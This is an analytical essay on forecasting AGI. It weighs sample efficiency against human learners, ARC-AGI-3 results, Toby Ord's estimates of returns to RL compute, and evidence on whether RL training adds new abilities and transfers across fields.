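The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them play under the same conditions. The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they solved. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which limits the cost to five times a person's, would exclude such a performance.

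Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November 2026. The list omits the harness, but its score for GPT-6 is the one achieved with an adapter, so the other near-perfect scores may also come from adapters. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored only 5.81%. Learning speed on this test varies widely among models that combine pretraining with RL.

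People may not have been as far ahead as the scores of March 2026 suggested. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, replacing the grids with short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, averaged 29 steps per level on these versions, compared with 47 for people. Five games is a small sample, and text may handicap people who are used to seeing a game. Still, part of the original gap probably came from the models' difficulty with grids or memory.

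The later scores may overstate how quickly the models learn. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models had learned the format of the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, since Gemini 3 used the correct colours in a puzzle without being told which colour each number stood for. A company could also train a model on thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. This is harder because the private games differ from the public ones, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to rule it out. If such training explains much of the rise in scores, the models resemble AdA in XLand, which learned new games quickly after long practice on similar ones.

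### What to count as experience

Suppose the Atari tester was 20 years old and had been awake for 16 hours a day. She would have brought about 117,000 hours of experience to her first game. DQN started each game from random weights and used about 45,000 hours of experience in total on the 49 games in the 2015 study. If her earlier life counts, DQN needed less experience than she did. Few people would accept this conclusion, because her 117,000 hours also taught her to talk and cross a road, but the choice of starting point can reverse the result.

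If pretraining counts as learning, models learn from far more language than people do. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20, so the model had over 100,000 times as much language. Needing this much text could become an obstacle in fields where people have written little down. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper claims that reasoning models can automate a domain only if the base model knows it well and a program can check the answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limits. Scores on the benchmark have risen since the paper appeared. Success at games built to be unfamiliar is evidence against the first condition, though the rules of such games are far simpler than those of most professions.

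The argument against counting pretraining as part of a model's learning time is that a company pretrains a model once and then uses the result in every copy and for every later task. When an accountant changes firms, nobody adds her school years to the time she took to learn the new firm's software. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could do her job needs to know how long an already trained model would take to learn that software.

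Defenders of pretraining often add that evolution did something similar for people. Natural selection shaped nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, and infants seem to start life with expectations about objects. But the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is less than 800 megabytes, far too little to hold anything like the contents of the web. Evolution must have passed on mainly a way of learning, along with a few useful expectations. This supports the view that people have a better learning algorithm. It also means a good learning algorithm can be compact, so researchers may find one without repeating evolution's search.

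A forecaster can reasonably count all of a learner's experience or only its experience of the task, but has to count the same way for machines and people. Comparing AlphaZero's 44 million games with the hours someone needs to learn the rules of chess is unfair to AlphaZero, because it leaves out what the person had learned before. Comparing Astra's few dozen moves with a human lifetime makes the opposite mistake, because it leaves out Astra's prior experience. It helps to record prior experience and task experience separately.

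| Learner | Before the task | On the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari tester | A childhood, about 117,000 waking hours by age 20 | About 2 hours per game | Sets the 100% mark |
| DQN (2015) | None | 926 hours per game | Above the tester on some games, far below on others |
| EfficientZero (2021) | None | 1.9 hours per game | 109% of the tester (median) |
| Five-network agent (Feigenbaum and colleagues) | None | 1.9 hours per game | 96% of the tester (interquartile mean) |
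| AdA (Adaptive Agents Team) | At least a century of simulated play | Minutes | Improves about as fast as people on 30 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra with the adapter (ARC Prize) | Pretraining and RL | Half the human number of actions, on average | 98.4% to 99.9% at the three highest reasoning settings |

For a forecast of AGI from RL on pretrained models, the third column matters more as long as developers can supply the experience in the second, which they can where text is plentiful or a simulator exists. Where neither is available, all the experience needed for learning counts, and the large numbers in the second column are a reason to forecast later dates.

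### From a gap to a date

A large gap in how much experience agents and people need delays AGI only to the extent that experience is scarce or slow to gather. Suppose a manager learns to launch a product after three attempts of a month each. If an agent needed more experience than the manager by the same ratio as DQN did compared with the Atari tester, it would need nearly 1,400 attempts, which would take 115 years in sequence. Many copies could practise in parallel, but somebody would have to provide 1,400 launches, and each might end in a single reward that carries very little information. AlphaZero could play the many chess games it needed in hours, but needing that many attempts in medicine or management would be crippling unless pretraining or simulation removed most of the need.

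Anyone who argues that human-level general intelligence is far off because RL agents have poor sample efficiency should say which tasks cannot be simulated and how much practice a pretrained model needs on them. Figures for DQN or AlphaZero can't be used to estimate that amount, because neither agent was pretrained.

A small gap in learning speed removes one argument for a late AGI date, but it does not show that AGI will come early. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. But Astra generally played within the human range once it had understood a game. A forecaster who put AGI in the 2040s mainly because models could not learn unfamiliar tasks quickly should now move some probability earlier. A forecaster who mainly doubts that models can handle long projects has much less reason to do so, because the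 median human attempt at one of these games lasted 7.4 minutes. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. A model could also score high and still have a weakness in continual learning, such as forgetting the game as soon as the session ends.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is a bad basis for a trend line because the cut-off and the squaring distort the pace of improvement. An agent that improves from six times the human number of actions to three times goes from 0 to 11%, and the next halving takes it to 44%. Steady progress in learning speed would therefore appear as no change for a while, then a sudden jump. The best scores are now at or near 100%, so the test can't measure much further improvement.

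## Estimating what more RL compute will buy

A model that learns slowly can still become very capable if its developers can pay for enough training. A forecast depends on how much a model improves with each tenfold increase in RL compute, and on how many more of these increases companies can afford. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, gave a pessimistic estimate of both in October 2025. He used a few public charts and simple arithmetic, so readers can easily find and change his assumptions.

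### Slopes on the o1 charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Accuracy rises in one chart as o1 receives more RL, and in the other as the trained model uses more inference compute by reasoning for longer before answering. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute, and each covers a factor of about 100. OpenAI at first left the numbers off these axes, but *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's revision of his essay from November 2025, reproduces a later version with labels that confirm the range.

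By Ord's reading, 100 times more inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. He treats the RL line as half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than 100 times. Using his exact end points gives a smaller factor of roughly 4,300, because a gain of 33 points from two tenfold increases is 16.5 points for each, and 60 points would therefore take about 3.6 increases.

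A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, supports the slope. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord also found that o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens, so here too a tenfold increase in RL compute had about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference compute. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had received ten times o3's RL compute. But Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison is weak evidence.

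Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls the data thin. The slopes come from a handful of points on one company's charts, and outsiders don't know the training details. Ord had argued that the other leading companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting much better returns. This inference is weak because a company with a steeper slope might have spent less on RL.

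A better algorithm can also change the slope. Epoch AI points to ScaleRL, a training recipe from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). On comparable benchmarks, its curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero. If OpenAI improved on o1's method by as much, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000. Epoch AI notes that the ScaleRL runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so nobody knows whether the improvement would carry over. Still, Ord's factor describes one company's methods in 2024 and 2025, which have probably improved since.

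### One GPT-sized step

AIME tests a narrow skill, so to estimate what RL could add to general ability, Ord uses the step from one GPT model to the next, from GPT-1 through GPT-4, as his unit. Each model took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He then converts that factor of 100 twice.

| Compute needed for one GPT-sized step | Factor | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 | Another step would be worth about as much as the earlier ones |
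| Inference | 1,000 | Exchange rates measured before reasoning models still hold |
| RL | 1,000,000 | RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, for every ability and at every scale |

Ord takes the middle row from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI. The last row doubles the exponent in the row above, from three to six. Because the conversions act on exponents, a modest error in either has a large effect on the answer. It would be about 30,000 if RL needed one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as inference, and 1,000 if a recipe as good as ScaleRL made RL scale as steeply as inference.

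Ord calls his result an educated guess, and a forecaster should use it as one end of a range. The result is also more hopeful than it first appears. He estimates that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025. By his exchange rate, that growth had delivered roughly one GPT-sized step while at most doubling the total cost of training.

### When RL stops being cheap

That step added little to total training compute because RL used almost none to begin with. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses R, the total is 1 + R, and a tenfold increase in RL compute raises it to 1 + 10R.

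| RL cost | Total training cost | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 |

By Ord's rule, each row gives the same improvement as letting the model write three times as many tokens. In the first row, a company spends 9% more on training and avoids tripling its running costs, which is an excellent deal. In the third row, its training cost rises to 5.5 times what it was before.

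Increasing RL tenfold after it reaches parity with pretraining can still be worthwhile. Suppose a company has spent T on training to reach parity and expects to spend S on running the model. Ten times more RL adds 4.5T to its costs, while using three times more tokens for every answer adds 2S, so RL is cheaper if S is more than 2.25 times T. For the next tenfold increase, S must be more than about 4.1 times what the company has spent on training by then. Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them, so one more increase beyond parity could make commercial sense for a company with enough customers. A whole GPT-sized step would be too expensive. Ord calculates that, starting from Grok 4, it would require replacing each of the 200,000 processors xAI used with five new data centres as large as the original and using five years of the world's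 electricity.

A forecaster needs a company's RL share to know which row it is in, but few companies publish one. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, collects estimates for the early reasoning models. It estimates that the RL that produced DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations and cost about $1 million, or 20% of the pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero. The two figures describe different models and use different counting methods, but a fivefold spread for the most open of the leading developers shows how rough such shares are. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models first trained on examples of reasoning written by stronger models, so their good scores don't show that so little RL is enough to advance the frontier.

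RL compute grew tenfold in the four months between the releases of o1 and o3. From these figures, Epoch AI forecast that at that pace it would catch up with total training compute within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. This has largely proved correct. RL compute had matched pretraining compute at xAI by July 2025 and exceeded it at Reflection AI by October 2026. At Beam's ratio of at least 1.7 to 1 between RL and pretraining, using ten times as much RL compute would multiply total training compute by at least 6.7.

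For a forecast, the slowdown in RL compute growth matters more than the exact gain from each tenfold increase. Growing tenfold every four months adds three orders of magnitude a year, while growing fourfold a year adds 0.6. With the method held fixed, slowing from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly gain from scaling RL by a factor of five. On Ord's AIME slope, that gain would fall from about 50 points a year to about 10. At the slower rate, a millionfold increase in RL compute would take ten years. A trend line fitted to the period from late 2024 to 2026 includes a one-off boost from RL that companies cannot repeat at the same price.

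Processors are not the only constraint. Epoch AI warns that developers may run short of suitable problems, and that the experiments needed to find good problems and reward models may cost far more than the final training run.

### How much a reward can teach

Ord has a further reason for expecting RL to scale badly. In RLVR the reward usually arrives once, at the end of an episode. If the episode can only pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p, the result carries at most

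H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. H is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and about 0.08 bits at 1%, because a failure that was almost certain teaches almost nothing.

*Bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares this with learning from being shown the answer. A model that gives the right answer 1% of the time gains −log2(0.01), or 6.6 bits, when it is shown the answer. That is about 80 times as much as it gains from hearing whether its own attempt was right. The difference is greatest for a model that knows little, which is why RL works much better after pretraining has raised the success rate. Self-play helps for the same reason, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%.

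Episodes are also long. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that each token carries about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. An episode of o1-era reasoning took 10,000 tokens or more and yielded at most 1 bit, which is at least 30,000 times less information per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an episode takes a million tokens, which raises the ratio to 3 million.

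This explains why RL needs so much compute, but it doesn't by itself explain a shallow slope. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve would lie further to the right and rise just as steeply. For the slope to be lower, the information gained per unit of compute has to fall as training goes on, which happens when episodes get longer. Suppose a model's answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, as R1-Zero's roughly did. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. That would halve the slope. But Ord's million-to-one estimate implies that RL's slope is a third of pretraining's, so longer episodes explain only part of the difference, and developers can limit their length.

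Bits also don't measure the value of what a model learns. Ord himself points out that much of the information in pretraining concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The reward in RL, by contrast, reflects whether the model's own method worked. *Bits per sample* adds that even texts explaining how to do a task seldom include the false starts and corrections that could help a model learn to recover from its own mistakes.

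The number of bits in a training signal is a poor guide to how much a model gains from it, as Reflection AI's Beam shows. If each attempt in Beam's RL run had earned only a pass or a fail, 100 million attempts would have carried at most 12.5 megabytes of information. At 3 bits each, the 33 trillion tokens on which Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 would carry about 12 terabytes, a million times as much. Reflection AI nevertheless used more processor time for RL than for pretraining. That may have been too much, but comparing reasoning models with their base models makes it clear that RL contributes far more than a millionth of their ability.

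Developers can also raise the number of bits each attempt provides. Keeping only questions that the model gets right 20 to 80% of the time ensures at least 0.72 bits per attempt. Partial credit gives more, as does a second model that scores the intermediate steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats reward quality as something to scale in its own right, and notes that learned judges of intermediate steps require additional inference compute. These measures do little for a month-long project with no natural checkpoints. The information argument is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress on very long tasks than to expect RL in general to stall.

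### Curves that level off

Ord's straight lines cannot continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%, and he assumes they are the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve directly:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, R0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

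Suppose a run starts at 25% with a ceiling of 61%, B equal to 1 and Cmid equal to 10,000 processor-hours. The ceiling is ScaleRL's, and the other numbers are invented. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 processor-hours adds about 15 points, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. The next tenfold increase adds about 3, whereas a straight line drawn from the first two increases would have predicted another 15.

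The study used more than 400,000 processor-hours. In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. The ceiling differed between recipes. With an early recipe, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

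Saturation means Ord's straight line may be too optimistic, because a given model trained on a given set of problems may never reach the target, however long it trains. But the formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, and developers change both several times a year. A plateau in one run is a reason to change the recipe or the base model, but it is only weak evidence about the limits of RL.

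Changing the base model also changes the slope. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study this because language models are too expensive to train dozens of times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written out in chess moves, then applied RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Models with more pretraining started RL at a higher level and improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

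The best share of a compute budget to devote to RL rose with the size of the budget, from 5% to 32% for the chess model with 20 million parameters. If large language models behave similarly, better pretraining will make each unit of RL compute more effective, and a slope measured on o1 will be too low for its successors. It is far from certain that they do, because chess has exact rules and a small set of moves. The steeper slope also requires more pretraining, which Ord believes has stalled.

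Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of such curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and found that a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) and an S-curve fitted its scores almost equally well. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all tests, but much less so for coding and planning.

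So a forecaster cannot tell from the early part of a run whether it will level off. The successful predictions in these two studies extend to two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas Ord's estimate for a GPT-sized step extrapolates a line across six orders of magnitude. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for RL follow power laws in compute. This should help developers plan large runs, but they can't tell from good settings how capable the resulting model will be.

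### The price of longer reasoning

If RL compute becomes expensive, companies can still let their models think for longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the improvement so far has come from longer thinking. He compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumes was its base. On a set of hard school mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 points. He attributes 6 points to better answers at the same length and 28, or 82% of the gain, to reasoning up to 30 times as long. He attributes 63% of the gain on graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock version of AIME to longer reasoning.

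Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had used the same data and, by Ord's account, split the credit about evenly between RL and the use of more tokens. It credited RL with the improvement that remained when the reasoning model's thinking was switched off, but in that mode the model still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. Ord's correction is sound but easy to misread, because the earlier model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and RL taught its successor to do so. RL therefore contributed to the whole improvement, and the 82% is the share that requires extra compute every time someone uses the model.

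Ord and Epoch AI disagree mainly about whether those costs will hold AI back. Epoch accepts that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but replies that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, which is equivalent to about 5 a year. Prices fall because smaller models learn from larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and processors improve.

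Epoch AI also cautions that below some size a model may be too small for general work, and that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and to look better on benchmarks than in use. Its figures describe abilities that some model already has, whereas Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching new ones. Both can be right, and which matters depends on the definition of AGI. If the first system able to do the required work costs 50 times as much as a person, it would immediately meet a definition that ignores cost, but its price would have to fall tenfold to meet the LEAP panel's limit of five times the human cost. That would take between 12 and 17 months at Epoch AI's rates.

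Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related point, cited by Epoch AI, that even the initial cost should be compared with what a person would charge for the same task. If an AI does $2,000 worth of work for $50, its developer can multiply the inference compute by 40 before a person becomes cheaper. In that case, Ord's argument that inference costs must rise tenfold or more is no reason to expect companies to stop scaling. It becomes a reason as the cost of AI approaches the human wage, so forecasters should compare the two on the longest tasks that models can do, where costs are highest.

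RL does not have to make reasoning longer, either. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Meta doesn't say how large the reduction was, but the sequence suggests that some of the extra length in early reasoning models was unnecessary.

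### Will progress slow from 2027?

In an October 2025 essay, Ord wrote that a further tenfold increase in RL compute might bring one more jump in reasoning ability. In November he revised this to "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. In 2026 he said that he expected some slowing that year, though not necessarily much, and appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and that companies could afford roughly another tenfold increase after that. He also warned that a benchmark that ignores cost might hide the slowdown, because companies could keep scores rising by spending more on inference.

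It is too early to judge the forecast, but some of its premises can be checked. The claim that companies would no longer be able to increase RL compute cheaply has held up well, at least at xAI and Reflection AI. The companies with the strongest models have not published the share of their training compute that goes to RL, so some of them may still be able to increase it cheaply.

The idea that returns are about to shrink has less support. Meta reported in April 2026 that Muse Spark's accuracy on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and that accuracy on problems held out of training also rose smoothly. In August, the company said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for the next version and widened the range of training environments (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Reflection AI says that Beam's scores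 were still rising when its run ended. These are companies' accounts of their own products, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is what Ord expects. They show that RL had not hit a ceiling at the scales these companies had reached by late 2026, but not what another 100-fold increase in compute would bring.

Progress in 2026 shows no general sign of slowing either. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit both accounts. Its best run was expensive, as one would expect if progress depended on inference, but the model did nearly as well with its reasoning setting at "none", so it must have gained something besides the ability to think for longer. The cause may be better pretraining, as OpenAI's chief scientist claims for the company's models generally. Epoch AI notes that models are improving quickly at problems they must solve without writing out any steps, and that RL does not seem to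 be the reason.

The effect of slower RL scaling on overall AI progress depends on how much of the recent progress came from RL scaling. Suppose it supplied half, and its contribution now falls by a factor of five because RL compute grows fourfold a year instead of tenfold every four months. If the other half continues unchanged, progress drops to 60% of its former pace. If RL scaling supplied only a quarter, the pace drops to 80%. If better recipes also double the slope, these figures rise to 70% and 85%. Ord has suggested that scaling in general might become about half as important as before, which is roughly in line with these estimates. On these numbers, a forecaster who had expected AGI after four more years at the recent pace would move the date back by one to three years, an appreciable delay but much shorter than a factor of 1,000,000 seems to imply.

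A company could provide better evidence by publishing the RL compute of two successive models with the same base, along with their scores at equal numbers of tokens. Outsiders cannot isolate the effect of RL compute by comparing released models, because the models also differ in pretraining, data and algorithms. Until a company publishes this, rising scores in 2027 would count against Ord only if they rose faster than the cost of reaching them.

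## Checking whether trained skills carry over to other work

More RL compute mainly improves skill at tasks where a program can check the result, and few jobs consist of such tasks. A shop manager's decisions take months to show their effect, and even then nobody can be sure a different decision would have done worse. If training on maths and code also makes models better at this kind of work, RLVR may cover most of the remaining distance to AGI. If not, RLVR could produce systems that write software better than any person but can't run a shop.

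In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin lists how much trained skills carry over to other work as one of the four main disagreements between people who expect superintelligence in about 2028 and people who expect it 15 or more years from now. He suspects that AI companies know more about this from their own experiments than they have published.

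### Does RL add abilities or sharpen old ones?

RL might teach a model new methods, or it might only make the model use its best existing methods more often. In the second case, the base model limits what RL can achieve, so RL can make the model capable of a new kind of work only if pretraining has nearly done so already.

Researchers look for this ceiling by giving the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

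pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

RL can make a model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. After RL, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little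 of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one school mathematics test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Luck is even less likely to produce a program that passes all its tests. By contrast, a model that learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

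The best-known result on the other side comes from ProRL (2025), an Nvidia project that applied RL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reported new abilities. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, compared ProRL's models with the starting model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48, 39 were outside mathematics. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. ProRL's claim therefore holds for some puzzles, though the trained model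 lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

Some of these losses come from how developers run RL. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of methods the model tries. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

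Chen and colleagues make a good case that the losses are avoidable, but they have weaker evidence that RL adds new abilities or takes models far beyond their base. Their full method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30, but raised it by at most 0.4 points on three larger tests. They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. But a model that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so some of these abilities may have been rare rather than absent.

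In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They pretrained a small network on images in which some classes were much more common than others, then applied RL. Training on the rare classes at first widened the range of images the network could classify, but the network later forgot the common ones. They suggest that RL similarly expands what a language model can do in unfamiliar fields, where there is little to forget, but that in mathematics, which pretraining covers well, forgetting hides the gains. This fits ProRL's results, although an image classifier is only a rough proxy for a language model. Nguyen and colleagues also found that RL barely changes a language model's internal representations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RLVR changes a model's final outputs but not its internal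 representation of arithmetic errors.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates abilities by making the model more reliable at simple steps until it can combine them. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. RL has only improved the individual steps, but the model can now do a task it almost never completed before.

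For work that no program can check, pass@1 matters much more than pass@256, because someone would have to find the one good answer among 256. A model that could already do a job badly and erratically might become good at it through sharpening alone. However, sharpening does little for steps that the base model almost never gets right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RLVR can make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only rarely. Even so, if Yue and colleagues are right that RL "only sharpens", that is a weaker reason to rule out early AGI than the phrase suggests. These experiments used small models and mostly short training runs, so none of them settles what RL does at the scale of Beam or GPT-6 Astra.

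### From maths and code to other fields

A direct way to test transfer is to train a model in one field and test it in another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter base model in *Where and What to Reward?*. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same RL algorithm, and only the prompt type and reward source varied. In one run a program checked answers to maths problems, and in another a reward model trained on human preferences scored replies to everyday requests.

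| Test | Base model | RL on maths, checked by a program | RL on chat, scored by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition-style maths (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The last row gives the percentage of replies that a language-model judge preferred to a reference model's, after correcting for length. Maths training carried over almost completely to programming, although the maths prompts contained hardly any code. It also helped with open-ended requests, but only about half as much as training on such requests did. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached 30.3, which did not close the gap.

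Some of the apparent transfer may come from learning to format answers. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained with a program that checks final answers also learns to present its answers in the expected form, and a base model has much to learn about that. Yin and colleagues showed that most of the improvement in mathematics came from better reasoning, but they did not report the same analysis for programming or chat.

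The reward model's success matters as much for a forecast as the shortfall of maths training. It means that developers can use RL to train models directly on open-ended work, without relying on transfer, as long as a second model can judge the results well enough. Developers also use marking schemes, and *CARE-RL* (2026) cites several studies that use them to extend RL beyond checkable tasks. But a year of management is much harder to judge than a reply of a few paragraphs, so learned rewards are least reliable for the kind of work where transfer is also most doubtful.

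Agents, which act over many steps, show a sharper drop. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five: a web shop, a search task, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Skills carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy shopping tasks went from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard ones. Skills hardly carried over to other environments, where the average gain was about 3 points, compared with about 41 in the training environment. After training in the grid world, the model's score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on several environments gave better overall results, with little forgetting.

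Developers of larger models report conflicting results. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that RL on more than 100,000 programming tasks also improved other agent work, mathematics and general reasoning. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that RL confined to code and search did not improve scores on three tests of tool use, while RL on a wide range of artificial agent tasks did. Both companies trained at a scale that academic groups can't match, and no one has independently checked either result. The results may differ because of the tests used, since mathematics is much closer to programming than using unfamiliar tools is.

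Familiarity from pretraining seems to explain much of the variation in transfer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of RL environments, describes strong transfer among maths, code and science, which make up much of the pretraining text, and very little for abstract logic. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of test scores. Training on maths raised the minimum for code, database queries and general reasoning, but training on those subjects did little or nothing to raise the minimum for maths.

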